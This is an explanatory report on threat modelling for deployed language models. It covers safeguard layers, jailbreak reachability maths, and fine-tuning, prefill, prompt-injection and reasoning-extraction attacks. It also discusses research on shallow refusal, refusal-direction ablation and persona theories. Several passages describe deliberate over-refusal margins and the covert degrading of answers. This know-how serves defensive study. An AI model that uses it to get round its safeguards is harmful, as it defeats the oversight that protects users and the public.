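# Threat modelling for deployed language models: what attackers can and cannot reach behind a safety-tuned interface

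## What stands between a user and the model

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most people use one through a hosted service, where the model runs on the provider's machines and users exchange text with it through a website, an app or a programming interface (API). Providers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train their models to decline dangerous requests, such as requests for help with a biological weapon or with breaking into a computer network, and they put further checks around the model. Security researchers call a way of prompting that gets past these safeguards a jailbreak.

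Threat modelling is a practice from computer security. Before arguing about whether a system is safe, its defenders write down who the attacker is, what they want, what they know, what they can access, how much they can spend, and what would count as success. For a hosted language model, access is the difficult part to specify. An ordinary user can access only one text box, and several other components, most of them hidden from the user, sit between that box and the model. A defender who is wrong about what those components do will also be wrong about what an attacker can get.

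### The path of one request

Arrangements differ between providers, but the public documentation of Anthropic and OpenAI is enough to trace a typical route.

The first barrier is the user's account, which determines which models they can reach and may change the safeguards applied to the same prompt. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Claude Fable 5.2 needs no access approval on the company's API, while Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same capabilities, is available only to organisations that have passed one of its verification programmes. OpenAI has a comparable scheme, Trusted Access, for cybersecurity work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post on preparing its Astra model for release, also describes a stricter refusal boundary for accounts that the company assesses as higher risk. In May 2025, Anthropic described vetting some customers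 by hand and then giving them models without certain output filters.

The next layer is a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that flags or blocks text. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, lists the categories of request its classifiers decline: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to make the model write out its private reasoning, and a general category for everything else in the usage policy. If a request is refused before the model has produced any output, the user gets an empty answer, usually with a label for the category. The label helps honest developers fix prompts that trigger a refusal by mistake, but it also gives attackers a hint about which check they ran into. Developers can have the API pass a declined request to another model, sometimes a less capable one, and the response then names the model that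 wrote it.

A request that isn't blocked reaches the model together with a system prompt, the standing instructions that the provider or the app's developer places in front of the user's message. Both sit in the context window, the stretch of text that a model can take into account at once. Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, describes the window as a short-term working memory that pools user inputs, system messages and the output of other components. The instructions can change during a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), if a classifier detects that a user may be seeking spam or malware, the company can automatically add instructions to the system prompt to steer the answer.

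Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. On Claude Fable 5.2, the user cannot switch this private reasoning off. Developers can ask for a summary of it, but a prompt that asks for the full text may trigger a refusal. The provider can inspect the reasoning. OpenAI, for example, runs classifiers over Astra's reasoning and actions, mainly to catch the model itself doing something nobody authorised.

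Output classifiers check the model's answer as it streams to the user. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, starting with the Claude 4 models, these classifiers can stop an answer partway through, when the user may already have part of it. Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial answer, but an attacker can keep it.

The last stage is review after the conversation ends. Claude Fable 5.2 requires 30 days of data retention. Anthropic says it summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries for patterns that look like violations only in aggregate. It uses this method for potential cyber misuse, among other things. It can then warn users or close their accounts. Staff also watch social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums for signs of misuse. This review cannot take back an answer, so it affects only later attempts by the same attacker or others.

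Here, "hidden component" means only a part of a deployment that users are not meant to see or touch, such as the system prompt, the private reasoning or the filters. People sometimes call these parts "hidden layers", but in machine learning a hidden layer is a stage of calculation between a neural network's input and output. A network has hidden layers even when its owner runs it on a laptop and can inspect every number in it.

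### How the model picks its words

Models work in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. A Claude token is roughly 3.5 characters of English, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one at random, weighted by these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* calls this procedure "auto-regressive". Because the choice is random, one prompt can produce many different answers, and whether a harmful request gets through depends partly on chance.

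Three settings affect the draw. Temperature controls how random it is. If a token has probability q at temperature 1, its chance at temperature T is proportional to q^(1/T), so low temperatures favour tokens that were already likely and high ones make the probabilities more even. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p (or nucleus sampling) adds tokens in order, starting with the most likely, until their total probability reaches a set value. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* gives an example in which tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and top-p is 0.5. A and B together reach 0.5, so C is excluded. The draw then picks A 60% of the time at temperature 1 and about 69% of the time at temperature 0.5.

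The cut-offs matter to an attacker because a token they exclude has zero probability at that step, whereas temperature alone would only make it rare. AWS's *Request and Response*, a reference page for Amazon's cloud service, recommends top-k for removing the "long tail" of improbable responses. Google Cloud and Anthropic both warn that identical requests can still produce different answers at temperature 0, even though that setting always takes the most likely token.

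Whether a user can change these settings depends on the model. Google Cloud documents all three for its Gemini models. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page limits temperature to 1.0 and top-p to values of at least 0.99, and does not allow top-k. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic tells developers to leave all three out. The API also returns an error for a prefill, which on some interfaces lets a user write the opening words of the model's answer. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference warns more generally that support for parameters varies, particularly on newer reasoning models. An attack that depends on changing one of these settings may therefore work on one service and be impossible to attempt on another.

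The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but, as Anthropic notes, is not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions. Further training on additional data (fine-tuning) turns it into an assistant. This often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank sample answers and the model is trained to produce answers like those ranked higher. Safety training is the part of this later work that makes a model more likely to refuse harmful requests, but it does not guarantee a refusal. On OpenAI's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

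### The attacker in five parts

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a widely used classification from the US standards agency NIST, sorts attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goals, capabilities and access, and knowledge, and by the type of system and the stage of its life cycle at which the attack occurs. A threat model for jailbreaks should also list the attacker's budget and the success criterion as separate items. The budget matters because a model's output is random, so repeated attempts are more likely to succeed. The success criterion has to be specified because no natural line separates a harmful answer from a vague or useless one.

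Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested seven small models whose weights anyone can download. Their study is a worked example of the five parts.

| Part | What it settles | In Niloy and Rahaman's study |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What the attacker wants from the model | Harmful, dangerous or policy-violating content |
| Knowledge | What the attacker knows about the service | Nothing about the system prompt, training data or alignment procedures |
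| Access | What the attacker can touch | Text in, text out |
| Budget | How many attempts, how much time and money | Multiple queries in the stated threat model; one sampled answer per prompt in the experiment |
| Success criterion | Which answers count | A judge model labels the answer harmful or partly harmful |

In the budget row, the threat model allows the attacker to keep trying, but the experiment ran each prompt once, at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9. The results therefore describe a less persistent attacker than the one in the threat model. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), a paper on automated attacks, is clearer on this point because it gives its attacker a finite query budget, which caps the attempts at each harmful behaviour.

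The last row matters even more. Across all seven models, 29.1% of prompts succeeded if partly harmful answers counted as successes and 2.6% if they did not. The choice of judge also changed the models' ranking. Llama-3.1-8B was the second most resistant under the judge model, with an attack success rate of 18.4%, but the most vulnerable under a simpler check that searched for stock refusal phrases, at 40.8%. Much of that gap arose because the simpler check did not recognise curly apostrophes and so counted 49 of the model's refusals as failures. Niloy and Rahaman have not yet validated either judge against human labels, so even the better figures are provisional.

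*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, uses the two standard levels of attacker access, black-box and white-box. A black-box attacker sends text and sees text, and may adapt prompts to the replies or practise on a different model. A white-box attacker holds the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and can compute directly which inputs will change its behaviour. Grey-box access falls between the two and adds something to text access, such as the ability to fine-tune the model or see its token probabilities. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2023) found that fine-tuning GPT-4 on as few as 15 harmful examples, or 100 benign ones, could remove its core safeguards. Providers now withhold some of these features. Anthropic's API does not currently offer fine-tuning, and users in an OpenAI developer forum thread, *GPT 5.2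 LogProbs support removed?*, report getting an error when they request token probabilities from reasoning models, though one of them still got some from GPT-5.1.

This discussion assumes that the attacker is a malicious user typing into an interface that the provider has opened to them. A third party can also attack without logging in, by planting instructions in a web page or document for the model to read while it works for an innocent user. Pelrine and colleagues showed that instructions in retrieved documents could hijack GPT-4's answers in this way. Vassilev and colleagues classify this technique, indirect prompt injection, separately from direct prompting. The distinction is useful because the account belongs to the victim, so the provider learns nothing about the attacker by checking it.

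### What "reachable" means

For a fixed harmful goal G and input x, let p(x) be the chance that one attempt with x, under the settings in force, gives the user an answer that is both harmful and useful for G. *SelfDefend* (2024), a paper on defences, similarly describes the attacker's aim as finding the prompt that makes a harmful response most probable. To assess the answer, Xu and colleagues have a judge compare it with the original harmful request. They leave out the reworded prompt that the attacker sent because it may look little like what the attacker wants.

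This p(x) belongs to the whole service. It is the chance that the input classifier lets x through, times the chance that the model then complies, times the chance that the output classifier lets the answer out. N independent attempts succeed at least once with chance

1 − (1 − p(x))^N

which, for a prompt that works one time in a hundred, passes 60% by the hundredth attempt. G is reachable if some permitted x, and some N within the attacker's budget, bring this figure up to a level that the defender has decided in advance not to tolerate.

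The definition would be useless without the budget. Under plain sampling with no cut-offs, every token has a probability above zero, so a model could produce almost any text, including a perfect recipe for anything, if an attacker could keep sampling for longer than the age of the universe.

An attacker raises p by finding a better prompt. The interface limits which inputs x they may send and which settings they may use. *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (2024) lists the usual limits on the input: a maximum length, the system prompt, and special formatting tokens that users cannot enter. The attacker can change everything else in the prompt.

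An attacker's budget limits the number of attempts, N, and providers can raise the price of each one. Anthropic charges for requests refused before any output in three categories (biology, competing AI models and private reasoning) to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. The charges are small. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, ten thousand refused prompts of 500 tokens each cost $40. Rate limits, which also count refused requests, and the risk of losing the account probably deter a determined attacker more.

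Those same measures weaken the formula's assumption that attempts are independent. If the provider closes an account after the twentieth attempt, the attacker can't use it for another. On Anthropic's API, once a conversation has fallen back to another model, later requests in it that allow fallback go straight to that model for about an hour, so a retry there samples from a different distribution. Sending the same x again makes the model sample a new response, but a classifier that blocked x the first time may well block it every time. In that case, p(x) is zero and the attacker has to change x.

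## Four views of what an attacker can reach

A threat model needs an assumption about what an attacker can reach, and defenders of language models start from four different ones. Some rely on withholding, since an attacker cannot exploit what the interface does not provide. Others assume full reach, so that for anything the model can do, some input will elicit it. A third group expects every safeguard to fail given enough effort and tries to increase the effort required. The last group judges a jailbreak by its gain, or what it gives an attacker beyond other available tools. Few defenders hold only one of these views. Anthropic, for example, withholds some information, tries to make attacks harder, and considers how much an attacker would gain.

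### Withholding parts of the system

The case for withholding is clearest for the weights. Keeping them private prevents white-box attacks on the model, including those that alter its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer). Withholding interface features can also block attacks. Pelrine and colleagues removed GPT-4's core safeguards through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which is impossible if the provider offers no fine-tuning. Agno, which makes software for AI agents, reports in its release note *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) that Claude models from version 4.6 onward do not accept a prefill. Whatever Anthropic's reason, this blocks attacks that depend on prefilling.

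Providers have mostly given reasons other than stopping jailbreaks for hiding their models' reasoning. When OpenAI released o1, its *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) cited user experience, competitive advantage and monitoring. The company wanted to be able to check the reasoning for signs of trouble, such as a model manipulating its user. That works only if the model writes freely, so OpenAI could not train the reasoning to comply with its policies. Because untrained reasoning might contain things the company would not accept in an answer, it chose to show users a summary. An attacker who could read the raw reasoning might therefore find material that the answer leaves out, though OpenAI did not spell out this consequence.

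Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, its documentation for the Claude 4 models, gave "preventing misuse" as a benefit of showing summaries. In 2026 both companies wrote at length about one kind of misuse, distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, calls reasoning a prime target because it reflects how a model reaches its answer, and warns that whoever copies a model's abilities may not copy its safety measures. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, likewise treats protecting exact reasoning as a matter of cybersecurity. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, summarises the OpenAI experiment behind this, in which student models trained on coding and defensive security tasks did better when they learned from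 exact reasoning than from summaries. For an attacker, a capable copy without safeguards is better than a jailbreak because there is no longer an interface to get past.

Keeping the reasoning private takes some engineering because the reasoning has to leave the provider's servers. Developers who use Anthropic's API receive an encrypted copy of Claude's full reasoning with each answer and send it back on the next turn so that the model can continue where it left off. They could not read this copy, but Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that a user could edit the messages before it and get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning. The API now checks that the reasoning comes back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it. If they differ, the API returns an error or, if the developer prefers, drops the reasoning and continues. On several recent models, only the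 account that created the reasoning, or one linked to it, can use it, so distillers who lose an account cannot simply carry their transcripts to a new one.

These measures appear to work well against copying. Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that new methods cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. O'Shei reports that the success rate on an OpenAI test of attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Both results are about how hard it is to take the model's reasoning. A provider could do well at preventing that and badly at preventing harmful answers, or the reverse.

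A provider can also hide the fact that a safeguard has acted. Willison (2026) quotes an example from the system card for Claude Fable 5, the technical report that accompanied the model. To enforce its ban on using Claude to develop competing models, Anthropic planned to make the model less effective without telling the user, for example by modifying the prompt or steering the model's activations. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. An attacker who gets a poor answer then cannot tell whether it came from a safeguard or from the limits of the model, and neither can an honest user. Anthropic kept its interventions visible for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and its guide for current models lists competing AI models among the categories that its classifiers openly decline.

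The obvious weakness of withholding information is that it leaks. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes operators who targeted protected reasoning from early July onward. They manipulated their exchanges with the model rather than breaking the encryption or getting into a database. O'Shei also objects that withholding hurts customers, who pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an automated process is going wrong. Defenders should expect little protection from secrecy if leaks recur faster than providers can close them, or if attackers do just as well by practising on open models.

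Anthropic does not count extracting Claude's system prompts as a successful attack, though they are an obvious target. It publishes the prompts and says that it does not intend to prevent techniques that make the model reveal them.

### Assuming full reach

The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper argues for testing models against attackers who have more access than real ones will have. His argument starts from the number of possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible strings of 20 tokens, compared with roughly 10^80 particles in the observable universe. A test team can try only a tiny fraction of these strings, so it will always miss some failures, and an attacker needs to find only one of them.

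Casper also reads the research as showing that it is hard to change what a model fundamentally knows by fine-tuning, so harmful abilities remain and can resurface after an attack, an anomaly or a later modification. If that is right, a team that searches for jailbreaks and finds none has learned rather little, because the ability is still there and the team has tried almost none of the possible inputs.

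Casper's remedy is to attack the model from the inside. A tester can change its activations while it runs, or fine-tune it on a few harmful examples, and see how easily this undoes its safety training. Engineers use a similar margin, called the factor of safety, when they design a building to carry several times its expected load.

Someone who holds the weights can also type text into the model, so they can get everything from it that a text-only attacker can, and possibly more. If a harmful answer is out of reach even with the weights, it is also out of reach through the text box. The converse does not hold, because a model that produces harmful answers after fine-tuning may still resist every prompt anyone ever sends it. Casper accepts that a user with only query access could not cause that particular failure.

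Passing such a test is also weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because testers cannot try every attack on the weights. Casper treats the claim that resistance to the tested attacks predicts resistance to unforeseen ones as a hypothesis still to be tested. What a test shows also depends on the amount of fine-tuning. With enough training data, a tester could teach a model something dangerous that it never knew, so the result would not show what the original model knew. But a handful of examples can hardly teach a long technical procedure, so if the model produces one after training on so few, it probably knew the procedure already.

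Full reach is better as a working assumption than as a factual claim. Taken literally, it is true of almost any model under plain sampling, so it is informative to a defender only when the attacker's budget is limited, and then it might be false. As an assumption, it is useful because it does not depend on the interface, and a provider may later add a feature or thieves may take the weights. It is the only sensible assumption for a model whose weights are public, and Casper criticises Meta for testing Llama 2 mainly through text when it was going to release the weights.

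A developer who accepts this view will try to change the model itself, either by removing dangerous knowledge or by making it hard to restore through fine-tuning. Casper described research on the second approach as very limited. Where neither method works, the developer must assume that users will get the capability when deciding whether to release the model. This assumption would be too pessimistic if a little fine-tuning immediately brought out some capabilities that skilled, well-funded attackers still failed to get through text after years of trying.

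### Raising the price

Anthropic also considers full robustness to jailbreaks "probably impossible" for any AI model, but draws a different conclusion. It stated this position in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published that June after a dispute with the US government over a reported bypass. The post compares jailbreaks to software vulnerabilities, which no program is immune to, though it notes that programmers can find and patch those more easily. Anthropic aims to make successful jailbreaks costly and laborious to produce, and to have further layers of defence behind the one that fails.

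One way to do this is what Anthropic calls a safety margin. Its classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, so a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary of what they block yields only material from this margin. An attacker needs a stronger jailbreak to reach anything dangerous. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier launch, knowing that the model would refuse more legitimate requests.

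The nonprofit research group FAR.AI writes in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), "Every frontier AI model has a price to break." It estimates what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Its estimates for four leading models differ more than a hundredfold. Price matters even when the attacker has plenty of money. A person whom one model refuses will probably try others, and FAR.AI describes what follows as a race between four outcomes: the person gives up, settles for something less severe, attracts the attention of security staff, or finds a model that complies. Each extra attempt makes the first three more likely.

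The effect of detection is easy to work out. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with chance p, and that after each failure the provider closes the account with chance d. The attacker's chance of succeeding before losing the account is

p / (p + d − pd)

If p is 1% and d is 5%, this comes to about 17%, whereas an attacker with unlimited attempts would almost certainly succeed. An attacker who can open new accounts can still succeed despite detection, but will need about six accounts on average, so the cost of the attack becomes largely the cost of accounts. Anthropic says distillers often use thousands of fake accounts.

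The hardest problem for this approach is that a jailbreak can take weeks of skilled work to find, but anyone can copy it once its discoverer posts it online. A provider therefore has to find and close jailbreaks quickly as well as make them hard to develop. Anthropic invites outside researchers to report them through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. FAR.AI cautions that its dollar figures measure how hard an attack is to find with its own toolkit, and that an expert can probably find more.

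FAR.AI concludes that everyone's security depends heavily on the weakest model available, because attackers can switch models. It proposes a minimum standard of defences that some developers already use. The case for making attacks harder would weaken if the best-defended models remained easy to attack despite such measures, or if published jailbreaks regularly spread faster than providers could respond.

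### Judging by gain

A successful jailbreak adds little danger if it only gives the attacker information they could have copied from a textbook. For this reason, the first axis of Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks is capability gain, which measures how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information they already have. A jailbreak that scores zero on this axis counts as informational, and the scoring stops.

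The idea predates the scale. In the debate over whether developers should publish model weights, researchers argued for assessing marginal risk, the danger that an open model adds to what people can already do with search engines, existing software and closed models. Showing that an open model could produce something harmful was not enough, since a library can supply harmful information too.

Cybersecurity shows why a provider would want this distinction. Finding flaws in a program is the same work whether someone means to repair them or exploit them. Security specialists have long held that finding and responsibly disclosing vulnerabilities helps defenders more than attackers, so a model that refused all such work would also do harm. Anthropic therefore aims to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find. It regards requests to find other vulnerabilities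 as low risk, although its safety margin still catches many of them. Anthropic also considers how much skill an attacker needs. An attacker gains less from a jailbroken model if it produces many possible exploits and only an expert can tell which ones work.

Under this view, a provider defends selectively: it blocks what would give attackers the most, responds fastest to jailbreaks that expose that material, and tolerates some that do not. This saves honest users from many pointless refusals, but it depends on getting the comparison right, which is difficult.

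An attacker's existing tools include other AI models. If one company's model is easy to jailbreak and as capable as the rest, jailbreaking a competitor's model appears to add little, and every company can point to the others as a reason not to worry. Distillation makes this worse because copies with weak safeguards add to what is freely available. Anthropic alleges in its post on distillation that the Chinese company Zhipu distilled the cyber capabilities of leading US models. An estimate of what one more jailbreak adds can be accurate even while the total danger keeps rising.

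Small gains can also add up. Anthropic allows for this by letting assessors raise a jailbreak's severity when it combines with other open findings, and never lets them lower the calculated level. If jailbreaks rated as low gain led to serious harm, that would count against the whole approach, because it would mean the comparison had missed something attackers value, perhaps the convenience of having scattered knowledge gathered for them.

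### How the views fit together

The views based on effort and gain are the easiest to combine, because an attacker will weigh one against the other when deciding whether to attack. Anthropic's scale includes both. Capability gain and breadth describe what a jailbreak provides, while ease of weaponisation and discoverability describe how little effort an attacker needs to use or obtain it. Withholding can join them if the provider treats secrecy as a way to increase the effort an attacker needs. Anthropic presents its protection of private reasoning this way, as making distillation campaigns more difficult.

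Those who assume that attackers can reach all of a model's abilities agree with those who try to make attacks harder that nobody can make a model fully robust. They disagree about what a provider may infer from strong safeguards. For example, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model, and that Fable 5 provides "no such unique offensive capabilities" because of its safeguards. If attackers can reach all of a model's abilities, Fable 5 has every ability that Mythos 5 has, and the safeguards only affect how long an attacker needs to reach them.

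Both descriptions can be accurate, and the choice between them matters most for the worst harms. Having to spend several thousand dollars would put off most people who want to write scam emails, but a government or a wealthy criminal group seeking a weapon might consider that trivial. A provider could reasonably rely on price to deter scammers while assuming that attackers seeking a weapon can reach everything the model is capable of.

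Assuming full reach can also help those who judge an attack by what the attacker gains. To estimate what a jailbreak might give an attacker, a tester first has to find out what the model can do, and attacking the weights is a good way to find out. The tester can then subtract what the attacker could get from other tools. The only real conflict is between full reach and a strong form of withholding, in which a provider tests its model only through the public interface and counts the secrecy of everything else as part of the result.

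### Where they part

What an attacker can reach depends largely on whether safety training removes a capability or only makes it less likely to appear. If training removes it, no input will bring it back, so full reach is the wrong assumption for that capability. If the capability is only less likely to appear, an attacker can look for ways to make it more likely again.

The views also differ on how much an attacker gains from making more attempts and rewording the request. Someone who assumes full reach expects the success rate to keep rising with effort. Someone who relies on price can accept this if the rate rises slowly enough that the attacker runs out of money or gets caught first. If the rate levelled off well below 100%, even under attacks designed for the particular defence, that would suggest some harmful answers are out of reach.

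Lasting secrecy matters mainly to those who rely on withholding, since the others can lose a secret and keep most of their argument. The reliability of filters matters more widely, because Anthropic's case for releasing Fable 5 rests heavily on its classifiers. Attacks on the model's weights cannot show whether those classifiers hold, because they are separate models. A tester could show that the main model is easy to break and still not know whether the classifiers would block its answer.

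How much an attacker gains from even a complete bypass depends on their skill and on the other tools available at the time. A tester also has to choose which attacker to imitate. Imitating a realistic attacker gives an estimate of what will happen under present conditions. Assuming more access than that adds a margin against surprises, but it may lead a provider to withhold a useful model because of attacks that no user could carry out.

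## Whether safety training removes a capability or makes it unlikely

A refusal alone is not enough to determine whether a model lacks a capability. A model that declines to explain how to break into a network may never have learned how, or training may have erased what it learned. The knowledge may also still be in the weights, with training having made the model unlikely to write the explanation.

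Most arguments about jailbreaks rest on one of three views of safety training. In the deletion view, it removes dangerous abilities from the model. In the mask view, it adds polite behaviour that hides a "real" model, which keeps every ability and perhaps has aims of its own. In the improbability view, safety training leaves most of what the model learned in pretraining but changes which text is likely to follow an ordinary prompt, and there is no "real" model hidden underneath.

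If safety training makes a capability unlikely to appear rather than removing it, a jailbreak changes the conditions under which the model produces text, much as a different first line changes how a story continues. If training deleted the capability, a jailbroken model could only produce confident text with no knowledge behind it. If training masked a hidden character, a jailbreak would reveal that character.

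### The mask, and masks all the way down

The mask picture comes from an internet meme, which Lambert's *What's With the Shoggoths?* traces to a drawing from December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's launch. It showed GPT-3 as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, and the version trained on human feedback as the same monster holding up a small smiley-face mask. People who like the picture see glimpses of what lies underneath when the assistant's manner slips, such as when certain rare tokens set off bizarre replies.

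A network trained to predict enormous amounts of text can produce many characters besides a helpful one, and its polite behaviour in ordinary conversation is poor evidence of what it will write in unusual conditions. The stronger claim, that an agent with its own goals is behind that behaviour, needs separate evidence. In March 2023 Robert_AIZI, a user of the online forum LessWrong, asked whether any such evidence existed, or whether the model could just be a pile of masks. The writer Gwern replied that masks do not compute, so something beneath them must be doing the acting. That is true, but the something could be machinery that produces every character without having goals of its own.

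*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published by Anthropic, gives the most developed version of the reply. In this account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The paper leaves open how much of the model's behaviour this explains. At one extreme, the network is a "shoggoth" with its own aims. At the other, it has no aims and runs characters much as an operating system runs programs. An intermediate possibility is a "router", a simple learned mechanism that picks which character to run.

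The evidence counts against both the view that a hidden agent sits behind the Assistant and the view that the model is a neutral simulator. Given a request for a poem without the formatting that marks a conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 treated the words as part of a code file and continued the file. A hidden agent would presumably do something more purposeful. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not neutral either. Researchers had it continue a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a harmless probability problem and a request to help poison a water supply. It gave "heads", the harmless task, an 88% chance and "tails" 1%. Across fifty such variants, the same model before post-training typically stayed near 50%. Post-training had therefore affected how the model wrote the user's text as well as the Assistant's, but the preference it introduced there was the Assistant's own, so the result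 is little evidence of a separate agent.

Prompting a model to reveal a secret goal does not reliably show whether it has one. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about concealing a secret goal, the model continued by naming paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training gave Claude this goal. The model drew on a familiar story to continue a prompt that implied a villainous AI.

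The persona account explains many jailbreaks. A prompt is evidence about who is speaking and what has happened so far, and once an answer has begun by complying, it will most likely continue to comply. The account is worse at explaining the near-gibberish strings that researchers find by automated search, since no sensible character would become more helpful after reading them. Marks and colleagues treat these strings as bugs that disrupt the network's portrayal of the Assistant, and compare them to getting a story's author drunk. This may be correct, but it gives no way to predict which strings will work. A defender who thinks only about characters will miss these attacks.

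### A proof about rare behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the improbability picture a mathematical form. They write the model's distribution over text, P, as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad part before anyone types anything, and safety training makes it small. A prompt s changes the weights. By the ordinary rule for updating on evidence, the odds of the bad part against the good part become

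α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

Text that is much more typical of the bad part therefore shifts the model towards it. If each such sentence multiplies the odds by e^β on average, the odds grow exponentially with the length of the prompt, and a small α is soon overcome. The theorem gives a sufficient length, in sentences, of

(1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

where ε is how close the model's average behaviour must come to the bad part's guaranteed level of badness, on a scale from −1 to +1.

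Because the bound on prompt length grows only logarithmically as the behaviour becomes rarer, defenders gain little by making it rarer. Making it a million times rarer adds only about 14/β sentences. From experiments on Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With ε at 0.1, the bound is between one and seven sentences. A system prompt that tells the model to behave well lengthens the required prompt in proportion to its own length, and so do the model's refusals earlier in a conversation. Choosing the best-behaved of n answers adds only (log n)/β.

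The proof requires that the bad part of the model, P₋, have non-zero probability, behave badly on average after every possible prompt, and stay distinguishable from the other part by at least β per sentence however long the text runs. Whether a real model divides up this way is an empirical question. The proof builds its prompt by sampling from P₋, which no attacker can do directly, so the experiments sampled instead from a copy of Llama 2 that the researchers had fine-tuned to behave badly. The resulting prompts made the original model behave badly within a few sentences.

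Those experiments, however, concerned attitudes, such as agreeableness and hostility to immigration, and the theorem covers only the score of the next sentence. A weapon design needs many correct sentences in a row, and the bad part of a model may produce a design but get the chemistry wrong. The result also doesn't account for classifiers that read the prompt or the answer, and a real context window limits the prompt's length. The argument does support the claim that strengthening a model's tendency to refuse does not make that tendency permanent.

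### Where the refusal sits

Two findings from 2024 suggested that safety training changed rather little. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared chat models with their base models, token by token, on harmful answers and found that they differed mostly over the first few tokens. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful output on 68.6% of the same instructions, but on only 2.1% when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot".

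Opening with a refusal is nearly enough to make a model without safety training look safe, and models tend to learn this shortcut during safety training. People who write example answers never begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it rarely practises recovering from one. Qi and colleagues added examples of such recoveries to the training data, and the resulting models often withstood common attacks better.

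The other finding comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, also from 2024, which computed the difference between chat models' average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing the resulting direction from the activations as the models ran stopped them from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. If removing one direction is enough to get an answer, safety training had suppressed that answer without erasing it. This attack requires access to the weights, so it shows what the model retains but not whether an attacker could get the same answer through prompts alone.

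Later work has complicated both findings. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that even where refusal is shallow, a model's internal signal that a text is harmful persists deep into an answer and grows clearer as the answer goes on. This holds when the researchers insert the formatting tokens that normally open the model's turn and read the activations there. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes safety training in current models as shallow, though it cites work from 2024 for this. Its method has the model assess the request before deciding whether to answer, which spreads the effect of training over that assessment.

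*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises 2025 research which found that many directions can each control refusal and that these directions form cone-shaped regions. It also describes other work which found that detecting that a request is harmful is separable from refusing it, so a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

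Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, examined eleven sets of prompts covering different kinds of refusal, such as declining to help with a crime, declining an ambiguous question and declining a task the model has no means of doing. Each set had its own direction, yet pushing the model along any of them raised refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Removing the safety direction made safety refusals collapse, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in the sets unrelated to safety. Refusing for safety reasons and refusing for lack of ability therefore rely on partly separate mechanisms, even though the wording users see may be nearly identical.

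### Fine-tuning as a test

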